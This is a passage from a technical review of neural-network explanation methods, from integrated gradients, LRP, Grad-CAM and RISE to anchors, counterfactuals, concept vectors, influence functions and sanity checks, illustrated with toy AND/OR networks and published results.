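xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Fong and Vedaldi derived the gradient-times-input formula from masking. They multiplied each feature by a mask value m, which is 1 when the feature is fully present, and took the derivative of the output with respect to m at m = 1. This measures how fast the output changes as m starts to fall. For a linear model, the plain gradient is the same for every image, but gradient times input depends on the image. Both take only one backward pass.

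Multiplying the gradient by the input does not fix saturation. At (1, 1) it multiplies each gradient by 1, so the scores for AND and OR are unchanged. It also has an implicit baseline of zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, noted that if black has the value 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises it. Multiplying by the image also makes maps look sharper, but some of that sharpness comes from edges in the photograph rather than from the network.

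SmoothGrad itself was meant to solve a different problem, which is that gradient maps look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the whole image. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image a very short distance in a random direction. To a person it looked the same throughout, and the network classified it correctly at every point, but the gradient for a single pixel fluctuated strongly. They therefore averaged the gradient map M over n noisy copies of the image:

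M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise).

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Setting σ to 10–20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. Each sample requires one backward pass.

Nobody knew what the correct map was, so Smilkov and colleagues compared the maps by eye, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. They acknowledged that the noisy maps might be accurate if scattered pixels are central to the network's decision.

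Sarpong and Commey specify more precisely what the method computes. If the gradients keep their signs, their average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed network, whose output at x is the original network's average output over the noisy copies of x. If the user averages absolute values, as many do for photographs, the result isn't the gradient of any smoothed network. Either way, the noise is usually too small to move the input out of a saturated region. With 20% noise on each input of OR, only about one sample in 5,000 brings x₁ + x₂ below 1, so both scores stay very close to zero.

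### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by using the gradient at many points, not just at the input. Their method, integrated gradients, follows the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The network receives the baseline at α = 0 and the full input at α = 1. In practice, a program adds up the gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

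In the AND and OR networks, both inputs equal α along the line. The AND output, ReLU(2α − 1), stays at zero for the first half of the line and rises over the second, so each input's gradient is 0 and then 1, averaging 0.5. The OR output, min(1, 2α), rises over the first half and is flat over the second, so each input's gradient is 1 and then 0, which also averages 0.5.

| Scores for x₁ and x₂ | AND | OR |
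|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Occlusion of one input | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Integrated gradients assign credit to the inputs of OR even where saturation makes the plain gradient zero, but they don't distinguish OR from AND. The output rises early on the line from baseline to input for OR and late for AND, and averaging the gradients along the line discards that order. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and DeepLIFT all give each input a score of 0.5 in both functions.

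Sundararajan and colleagues chose the method by means of axioms, properties that they thought any attribution should have. Their reason was that experiments could not separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network or from the effects of unnatural test images. The main axioms are:

- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature's score is not zero.
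- Dummy: a feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores.
- Symmetry: two features that play interchangeable roles and have equal values, in both the input and the baseline, get equal scores.

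Completeness follows from the chain rule. As α grows, the output changes at the rate Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, and integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change. Completeness can also be used to check the numerical integration. If the sum of the scores differs from the change in output by more than about 5%, the program should use more points. Plain gradients fail the sensitivity axiom, for example on the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

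The axioms narrow the choice of method but don't determine it. Any path from the baseline to the input gives complete scores, and Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only the straight line treats symmetric features alike. They added that the Shapley value, which averages over many paths, satisfies the same axioms. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value splits it equally. They called a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offer four other sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients within a class of methods.

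The user chooses the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended one with an output near zero and no signal in it, such as a black image or, for text, all-zero word vectors. It needs both properties, because a photograph of a microscope with tiny, carefully chosen changes can also score near zero for "elephant". With a black baseline, black pixels always score zero because they don't differ from the baseline, a problem shared with gradient times input. The straight path from the black image to the input image also passes through dim images unlike those the network learned from. Sarpong and Commey describe two variants that try to avoid these problems. One averages the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data, and the other follows a path from a blurred image to the sharp one.

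The method helped find faults in networks. In a network that predicted whether a molecule would act on a given target, several atoms got identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to a flaw in the architecture, which made atoms of the same type contribute identically if they had the same number of each kind of bond. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they required, the method showed that the name "charles" counted as evidence that a question was a yes-or-no question.

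### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP divides the output among the inputs instead of measuring how sensitive the output is to them. It treats the output value as relevance and passes it back through the network. Its central requirement, called conservation, is that the relevance in every layer adds up to the output f(x).

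The basic rule divides a unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If unit i has activation aᵢ and its connection to unit k has weight wᵢₖ, its contribution is zᵢₖ = aᵢwᵢₖ, and it receives

Rₖ · zᵢₖ / Σₕ zₕₖ,

where h runs over all the units that feed k. A unit's own relevance is the total it receives from the next layer. The whole calculation takes one forward and one backward pass.

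Bach and colleagues defined LRP by a set of constraints that many rules satisfy. They warned that conserving relevance doesn't guarantee a meaningful result. One rule they described conserves relevance but gives every feature the same sign as the output, so no feature can count against a prediction.

The basic rule breaks down when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit with relevance 1 receives contributions of 3 and −2.99, it passes back 300 and −299. The epsilon rule adds a constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum:

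Rᵢ = Σₖ Rₖ · zᵢₖ / ( Σₕ zₕₖ + ε · sign(Σₕ zₕₖ) ).

With ε = 1, the unit passes back about 2.97 and −2.96. These are reasonable sizes, but they sum to 0.01, so almost all the relevance is lost and conservation no longer holds. The 2020 paper *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used this rule with ε = 1 in the final layer of networks that classified tissue images, and a different rule in the convolutional layers.

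On a ReLU network without biases, LRP with a very small ε gives the same scores as gradient times input, as Sarpong and Commey note. With biases, networks that compute the same function can get different LRP scores. Suppose a network computes OR as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). At (1, 1) the hidden unit is 0 and the output comes entirely from the constant 1, so the epsilon rule gives both inputs zero. A network that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) has the same output for all non-negative inputs. At (1, 1) its hidden units are 2 and 1, with relevances of 2 and −1. Each unit splits its relevance equally between the inputs, so each input gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

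Sundararajan and colleagues had made the same objection with two networks that agree on every input:

ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) ) and ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) ).

At (3, 1), the basic LRP rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for one network and 2 and −1 for the other. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT's scores also differ between the two networks. The LRP scores contradict Sarpong and Commey, who list the standard LRP rules as implementation invariant.

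Whether the difference is a fault depends on what the user wants to know. If they want to know which inputs the output depends on, two networks with identical outputs should get identical scores. If they want to know how a network arrived at its output, there is reason to expect different scores, since the two networks do different calculations. Faithfulness concerns how the network arrived at its output, so implementation invariance can't be a test of it. But LRP's scores aren't faithful just because they differ. In the OR network where both inputs scored zero, a reader would conclude that neither input mattered, though the output would have been 0 without them.

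### Grad-CAM

Pixel-level maps can also fail to distinguish between classes. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, some gradient-based methods produce nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog". *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) addressed this by using feature maps from near the output of a convolutional network. Such a network slides small filters over the image, and each filter's responses form a feature map, a grid that keeps track of position. Filters in late layers respond to things like faces or wheels. An earlier method, CAM, also used late feature maps, but it worked only for one type of architecture, and other networks had to be modified and retrained.

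Grad-CAM takes the feature maps Aₖ of the last convolutional layer and the class score S. It gives each map a weight αₖ, the average of the gradient ∂S/∂Aₖ over all positions in the grid. The explanation is

ReLU( Σₖ αₖAₖ ).

The ReLU removes positions that count against the class. The method needs one forward pass and a backward pass through only the last few layers. The map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, and the program enlarges it to cover the image.

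In one experiment, the Grad-CAM researchers trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using photographs from an image search. It did well on similar photographs but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test set. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hair, and the search results were 78% male for doctors and 93% female for nurses. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy rose to 90%. Because the network improved when they changed the data according to the explanation, the experiment is better evidence for the explanation than a convincing map would be.

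Their test of faithfulness was weaker. They compared the maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 images and found an average rank correlation of 0.254. This was higher than the 0.168 to 0.220 for the three earlier methods they tested, but still low. Occlusion is also an imperfect standard, as OR shows.

Averaging the gradients is another weakness. If a feature map's gradient is +1 in one half of the image and −1 in the other, the map gets a weight of zero and disappears from the explanation, even though the network relies on both halves. A later variant, HiResCAM, skips the averaging for this reason.

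Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that the network assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner". Grad-CAM could still locate the cat and the dog, and the researchers presented this as a sign of robustness. It also means that a clear map for "cat" is no evidence that the network predicts "cat".

### RISE

A sliding square tests one region at a time. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hid random combinations of regions instead. For each mask, RISE fills a 7 by 7 grid with random ones and zeros, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random distance. Smooth masks avoid sharp edges that might confuse the classifier. RISE multiplies the image by each mask M, which darkens the hidden parts to black, and runs the target model on the result. With N masks, each of which keeps a cell with probability p, the score of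 a pixel is

(1 / (N·p)) · Σ f(x ⊙ M) · M(pixel),

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from the smoothing, this is the model's average output over the masks that keep the pixel.

With each input kept half the time, the same formula gives each input a score of 0.5 for AND and 1 for OR. A feature with no influence would score the average output over all masks, which is 0.25 for AND and 0.75 for OR. Each input therefore scores 0.25 above that level in both networks. Only the differences between pixels in a RISE map are meaningful, and these are the same for AND and OR.

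Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another, and the maps could still be noisy. They compared methods by deleting pixels in order of their scores and measuring the area under the curve of the class probability, where a smaller area means the probability fell faster. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, RISE scored 0.108, LIME 0.122, Grad-CAM 0.123 and the sliding square 0.142. The comparison favoured RISE because RISE used 8,000 samples to LIME's 1,000, and because the test deleted pixels by setting them to zero, as RISE does.

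Such maps can reveal a classifier's mistakes. In one example, a classifier wrongly identified a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suggested that the training data contained few black sheep.

### Optimized masks

Instead of averaging over thousands of random masks, Fong and Vedaldi searched for a single good one. Their mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 leaves the pixel alone and lower values blur it or replace it with a constant colour or noise. In what they called the deletion game, the aim is to destroy the class score while changing as little of the image as possible:

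minimise λ · Σ(1 − m) + f(masked image).

λ sets the penalty for deleting a pixel. The goal of the preservation game is to find the smallest part of the image that keeps the score high, by minimising λ · Σm − f(masked image).

These games distinguish AND from OR. If λ is small and the baseline is zero, the best deletion for AND removes one input's worth of signal, because that already brings the output to 0, while the best deletion for OR removes both inputs. In the preservation game, AND needs both inputs and OR needs only one. The size of the best mask therefore contains information that integrated gradients and Shapley values lose. But when one input is enough, the choice of input is arbitrary, and someone who sees a mask over x₁ alone may wrongly conclude that x₂ doesn't matter.

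Fong and Vedaldi found their masks by 300 steps of gradient descent, so the method needs the model's gradients, although the paper's title refers to "black boxes". They started from the smallest circle in the centre of the image whose blurring removed 99% of the score. This starting point also helps with saturation, since a search that began with the intact input of OR would have a gradient of zero and delete nothing.

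The search can also find masks that exploit the network's quirks. In one image, swirls along the rim of a cup stopped the network from recognising the cup, although it was still visible. In another, the mask added sharp patterns to the sky instead of deleting a pole. Fong and Vedaldi reduced the problem by optimizing a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, penalizing abrupt changes within it and shifting the image slightly at random, so that no mask could depend on exact pixel positions. The resulting mask therefore depends on a judgement about what a natural deletion looks like, as well as on the network.

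An advantage of the approach is that anyone can test each mask by editing the image. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce. Deleting the spoon by hand lowered the score more than deleting the jar, and the training images for that label appeared to contain more spoons than jars. For a truck, another method highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the truck's score from 0.717 to 0.850.

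### Access and current use

Occlusion and RISE need only queries, so they work on a commercial model available only over the internet, provided that it returns scores or probabilities. The other methods need access to the network's internals. Plain gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and optimized masks need only the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Grad-CAM also needs the activations of a late layer, and LRP needs the weights and activations of every layer, with a suitable rule for each type of layer.

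People still use many of these methods, although the networks in the original papers are now of historical interest. Deng and colleagues report that researchers apply attribution methods to vision transformers, image generators and large language models. Sarpong and Commey, writing in 2026, call integrated gradients the most widely used path-based method. Occlusion is common in work on language models, where the patch is a word or a sentence. In papers from 2026, Delaunay removes single words, and Chlenski and colleagues delete sentences. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanations for object detectors, still covers RISE. LRP now has versions for transformers, and Grad-CAM has several successors besides HiResCAM. A later form of optimized masks fixes the mask's area in advance, so the user no longer has to choose λ.

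In the table, every backward pass also requires a forward pass.

| Method | Access | Passes per explanation | Baseline | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gradients | 1 backward | None | Sensitivity of the output to each feature |
| Gradient times input | Gradients | 1 backward | Zero, implicitly | Signed score per feature |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | About 50 backward | None | Average sensitivity near the input |
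| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300 backward | Chosen by the user, often black | Signed scores that add up to the change in output |
| LRP | All weights and activations | 1 backward | None stated | Signed shares of the output |
| Grad-CAM | Late activations and their gradients | 1 partial backward | None | Coarse map of evidence for a class |
| Occlusion | Queries | 1 forward per position | Often grey | Drop in output for each patch |
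| RISE | Queries | 4,000 to 8,000 forward | Black | Average output when a pixel is kept |
| Optimized masks | Gradients | About 300 backward | Blur, constant colour or noise | One mask |

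## Rules, counterfactuals, concepts and training examples as explanations, from 2017

Researchers have developed other kinds of explanation to cover what attributions leave out. An attribution doesn't show which features are enough to determine the output, or how much a feature would have to change to alter it. Scores on pixels can't identify a property such as stripes, and scores on the input don't show which training examples made the network behave as it does.

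### Anchors

An anchor is an if-then rule about part of an input. When the rule holds, the target model almost always gives the same output, whatever the rest of the input contains. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposed these rules because users of LIME could not tell which other inputs an explanation applied to. If LIME gives "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", a user may expect "not" to be positive in other sentences, though it usually isn't.

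A rule A that holds for the input x is an anchor if

P( f(z) = f(x) | A holds for z ) ≥ τ,

where f gives the target model's predicted class and z is a randomly altered copy of x. The left side is the rule's precision, and Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95. A rule's coverage is the probability that it holds for an altered copy when nothing is kept fixed. The method looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those that are precise enough. It starts with no conditions, adds them one at a time, keeps the ten best candidates at each step, and estimates their precision by running the target model on samples. This took between a few seconds and a few minutes per explanation. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing earlier rules.

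In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) show a positive restaurant review whose anchor consists of the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine". The anchor's precision is 0.97, and 12% of the reviews in the collection contain all four words.

Unlike Shapley values, anchors distinguish the AND network from the OR network. At (1, 1), suppose that each input outside the rule is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In AND, keeping x₁ = 1 preserves the output only half the time, so the anchor needs both inputs. In OR, either x₁ = 1 or x₂ = 1 is enough on its own.

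Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's output on new cases, with the option of answering "I don't know". On census data about income, students who had seen one anchor made a prediction in 43.1% of cases and were always right. Those who had seen one LIME explanation made a prediction in 89.2% of cases, and 68.3% of those predictions were right. LIME therefore led to more correct answers overall, in about 61% of all cases compared with 43.1% for the anchor. After a second explanation, 87.4% of predictions were right with anchors and 89.9% with LIME.

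Anchors become long when an input is close to the decision boundary. One person in the census data had a 57% predicted chance of a high income, and the anchor listed nine of the person's twelve features, so the rule applies to almost nobody else. For a small neural network that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, the average anchor covered only 1.1% of the test cases.

An anchor can also omit a word that the prediction depends on. The standard software replaces each word outside the rule with a placeholder half the time. Suppose a positive prediction requires both "great" and "food", and "great" occurs five times in the review. At least one "great" remains in 31 of 32 copies, or 96.9%, so "food" alone passes the 95% threshold. Lopardo and colleagues proved that anchors can omit repeated words for this reason.

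Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, used a logic solver to search the whole input space for exceptions to anchors. They tested anchors for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. On four of five data sets, between 80.5% and 99.7% of the anchors had at least one exception; on the fifth, 3% did. For example, the anchor for a pit viper was "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins", which also fits a toad that the model correctly called an amphibian. The anchor condition allows exceptions in 5% of cases, so a single exception doesn't break it. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, therefore estimated the precision of anchors for small neural networks with weights of 1 and −1. The anchors were fairly accurate on some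 data sets and rather inaccurate on others.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar input that would have received a different output. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the sentence "The movie is not that bad", which is classified as positive but becomes negative without "not". This kind of explanation suits someone who has been refused a loan and wants to know what would have to change.

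Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, find the counterfactual x′ for an input x and a desired output y′ by solving

min over x′, max over λ, of λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term pushes the output towards y′, and the second keeps x′ close to x. In practice, the program minimises over x′, raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough. The distance is

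d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much it varies in the data. Dividing by it makes a change count for less in a feature that varies widely. Using absolute differences favours changes to a few features over small changes to all of them.

Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their previous grade average, their entrance exam score and their race, which the data recorded as black or white. One black student had a grade average of 3.3, an exam score of 28.0 and a below-average predicted grade. Under one distance formula, the counterfactual for an average prediction was an exam score of 33.5 and a change of race to white. For the same student and network, ordinary squared distance gave a grade average of 5.3, an exam score of 28.9 and, again, a change of race.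 For another student, squared distance gave a grade average of 8.4. The counterfactuals therefore depended on the distance formula as well as on the network.

Some counterfactuals changed the student's race, which showed that the network's predictions depended on it. But those for white students left race unchanged, so someone who saw only those would not have noticed this dependence. Wachter and colleagues warn that when a counterfactual leaves a feature unchanged, this is not evidence that the feature was irrelevant. For example, in AND at (1, 1), changing x₁ to 0 is enough to change the output, so the counterfactual need not mention x₂. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals.

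The same calculation can also produce an adversarial example, an image with changes too small to see that make a network misclassify it. People learn nothing useful from such an image. Wachter and colleagues therefore consider the method unreliable for images until researchers can better describe what a realistic image is. Even for tables, their method treats features as independent, so it may change one feature without changing the others that would change with it.

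### Concept vectors

For the network that distinguished doctors from nurses, Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hair, and the researchers had to infer that the network was using gender. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses a similar case to introduce TCAV, which can test directly whether a concept such as "woman" affected the score for "doctor".

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". To test the concept "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, and records the target model's activations for both at one layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the boundary between them and points towards the striped examples. For an image x with activation a, the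 directional derivative is

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v,

where h is the part of the network that turns the activation into the score for a class, such as "zebra". S is positive if moving the activation slightly towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S is positive. Because any two sets of photographs give some vector, the analyst repeats the process with different random sets and discards concepts that score no differently from random ones.

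Kim and colleagues tested TCAV against a direct measure of what networks relied on. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers, made some of the captions wrong, and trained networks on the captioned photographs. They then measured how much each network depended on the captions by removing them from the test images. The TCAV scores closely matched these measurements. When 50 people used pixel maps for the same networks to judge whether the image or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

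A TCAV score counts only the sign of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every zebra image scores 100%. The score also depends on the photographs chosen to represent the concept. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2023) reports that different sets of example images gave very different concept explanations of the same model. TCAV can test only concepts the analyst has thought of.

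### Measuring whether concepts explain the output

Unsupervised methods find concepts automatically. ACE cuts images into segments and groups segments with similar activations. ICE breaks activations down into non-negative parts, and CRAFT repeats this to divide concepts into smaller ones. MCD allows a concept to consist of several directions, and HU-MCD adds an image segmentation model to make those concepts easier to recognise. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, can also find concepts. For each concept, the user typically sees example image patches and an importance score.

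Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that checking whether a concept-based explanation is faithful requires a surrogate that combines the concepts to reproduce the target model's output. The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because readers have to combine the concepts in their heads. It should use everything the user sees, including the concepts' importances, and the test should cover the scores for all classes.

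Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness or SURF, applies to a network's last layer. That layer computes each class score, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the final activation plus a constant. SURF's surrogate is also a weighted sum:

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ · pᵢₖ,

where pᵢₖ is how strongly concept k for class i is present in the image and αᵢₖ is its importance. If a class has two concepts with strengths 1.5 and 4 and importances 2 and 0.5, the surrogate's logit is 5. SURF reports the average absolute error of the logits over all classes and half the sum of the absolute errors of the class probabilities. The second figure is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap.

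Some earlier measures deleted the most important concepts and recorded how much the network's performance fell. Kumar and Ahuja reject these because nobody knows how to delete a concept completely without affecting others, and because the network may behave unpredictably on the unnatural result. The others, which were used for ICE and ConceptSHAP, rebuilt the activation from the concepts and passed it through the network's own last layer. Neither ICE's measure nor ConceptSHAP's used the concepts' importances. ConceptSHAP's also trained a network with about a million weights to do the rebuilding, which is far more computation than a reader could do mentally.

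Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations whose quality they knew. For the perfect explanation, they used the network's last layer, with one concept per class in the direction of that class's weights. They then randomized the importances, and finally the concepts as well. The target model was ResNet-50 on Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 classes. Agreement in the table is how often the surrogate and the network chose the same class.

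| Explanation | Agreement, ICE's measure | Agreement, ConceptSHAP's measure | Agreement, SURF | Probability error, SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 100% | 0 |
| Random importances | 100% | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random importances and concepts | 3.3% | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

ICE's measure could not detect the random importances. ConceptSHAP's measure gave its highest agreement to the fully random explanation, so its result depended more on the trained network than on the concepts. SURF's errors rose at each step, but its agreement on the class hardly fell when the importances were random, so choosing the right class is weak evidence that an explanation reproduces the whole output.

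They then scored seven existing methods on the same network, with five concepts per class.

| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Agreement | Rank correlation over all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
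| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. One reason is that most of them find a class's concepts using only images of that class, so the concepts give poor scores for images of other classes. Using more concepts didn't solve the problem. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE barely improved or got worse on at least one measure, while MCD and HU-MCD improved and then levelled off. The sparse autoencoder also had the lowest errors on two other image classifiers, but on one of them, VGG11, it matched the network only 62.4% of the time.

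The ranking partly reflects how the methods define importance. ICE uses TCAV scores, which are shares of images and were not meant as coefficients in a sum. For MCD, Kumar and Ahuja set the importances themselves from the last layer's weights, which suits their surrogate. ICE may therefore score poorly because its concepts are wrong or only because its importances are on the wrong scale. The low rank correlations suggest that scale isn't the whole problem, but even the perfect concepts had a rank correlation of only 0.13 when their importances were random.

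SURF compares outputs, so it measures fidelity in the sense used here. Fidelity is better evidence of faithfulness in the last layer than elsewhere, because the network computes a weighted sum there. SURF does not work for earlier layers, which affect the output nonlinearly. It also doesn't measure whether people understand the concepts. Other researchers test this by asking people to predict the model's outputs. The perfect explanation in the first table has no error, but it explains "Dalmatian" by a single direction that represents "Dalmatian".

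### Influence functions

Another question is why a network learned to respond as it does. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics to estimate how an output would change if one training example had been missing. The direct way is to retrain the network without the example, which is too slow to repeat for every example. Influence functions estimate the resulting change in the loss, or error, on a test input x as

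(1/n) · ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here z is the missing example, n is the number of training examples, and the gradients ∇L are with respect to the network's weights. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. A positive result means z helped with x.

For example, suppose a model with one weight predicts the average of ten training values, the average is 10, and one value is 20. With half the squared error as the loss, H is 1 and the gradient for that value is 10 − 20 = −10. The estimated change in the weight from removing the value is (1/n) · H⁻¹∇L(z) = −1. The true average without it is 80/9, or about 8.89, a change of about −1.11.

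Koh and Liang compared such estimates with the results of retraining. For a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, the correlation between the estimated and actual changes in loss was 0.86. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that the estimates can be poor in larger networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae and colleagues, 2022) explains much of the gap by showing that, in deep networks, the estimates are closer to the effect of adjusting the trained network while keeping it near its current weights and outputs than to the effect of retraining from scratch.

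Influence functions have the same difficulty with OR as occlusion. If two training photographs are nearly identical, removing one may change nothing because the other remains, so both can appear unimportant.

### Datamodels and TRAK

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, removed many examples at once. They trained networks on random subsets S of the training data, recorded each network's output on one fixed test input, and fitted a linear model to the results:

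g(S) = b + Σ wᵢ · sᵢ,

where sᵢ is 1 if example i was in the subset and 0 if not. A datamodel is therefore a surrogate, much like LIME's, except that its features are training examples and each masked copy requires training a new network. The weights wᵢ are the explanation, and a penalty sets most of them to zero.

For CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data. The datamodels predicted the outputs of new networks well. Many classifications depended on few training examples. For about half the test images, removing a few hundred photographs chosen using the datamodel was enough to cause a mistake.

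Random subsets help with duplicates, because some subsets contain neither copy. If either of two photographs is enough for a correct answer, the linear fit gives each a weight of about 0.5. It gives the same weights if the network needs both, so the weights again don't distinguish OR from AND. A datamodel also describes the average result of a training procedure, so it may not fit the particular network being explained.

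*TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced TRAK, a method that approximates a datamodel with much less computation. It treats a trained network as linear in its weights, so that a gradient represents each training example, and compresses the gradients by random projection. The problem then becomes a logistic regression, for which a formula approximates the effect of removing an example. TRAK averages the results over several networks. Park and colleagues tested how well it predicted the outputs of networks retrained on random subsets of the training data. With a handful of trained networks, it matched methods that needed thousands.

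TRAK does not necessarily find the training examples a person would regard as the source of an answer. When Park and colleagues looked for the training texts that stated a given fact, a standard keyword search found them more reliably than TRAK did. But retraining a language model without TRAK's top examples reduced its accuracy on those facts more than retraining it without the texts that stated them.

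## Tests that attribution methods failed, 2017 to 2022

Researchers had often judged attribution maps by how convincing they looked. From 2017 on, several groups designed tests that don't require knowing the correct map. They randomized the network, shifted its inputs, or retrained it without the pixels that a method ranked highest. Others built networks for which they knew part of the right answer.

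### Randomizing the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) begins by comparing some popular attribution maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The pictures are very similar, although the edge detector uses no network. A map can therefore look right without containing any information about the network.

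The main test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compares each new saliency map with the original. If the map hardly changes, it can't help explain what the network learned. A second test trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorized more than 95% of them. That network has learned no real connection between images and labels, so its maps should also differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

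Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU, failed the first test because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. In the second test, its maps changed but still highlighted most of the digit.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how one compared the maps. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of layers. But when they kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the photograph stays visible in the map whatever the gradient is, and someone who looks only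 at absolute values won't see the difference between the original and randomized maps.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the choice of images can make a good method fail. If an image shows a handwritten digit on an empty background, the digit is the only thing a map could sensibly highlight, and an untrained network may respond to it too. The maps for the trained and untrained networks then agree even if the method depends on the weights.

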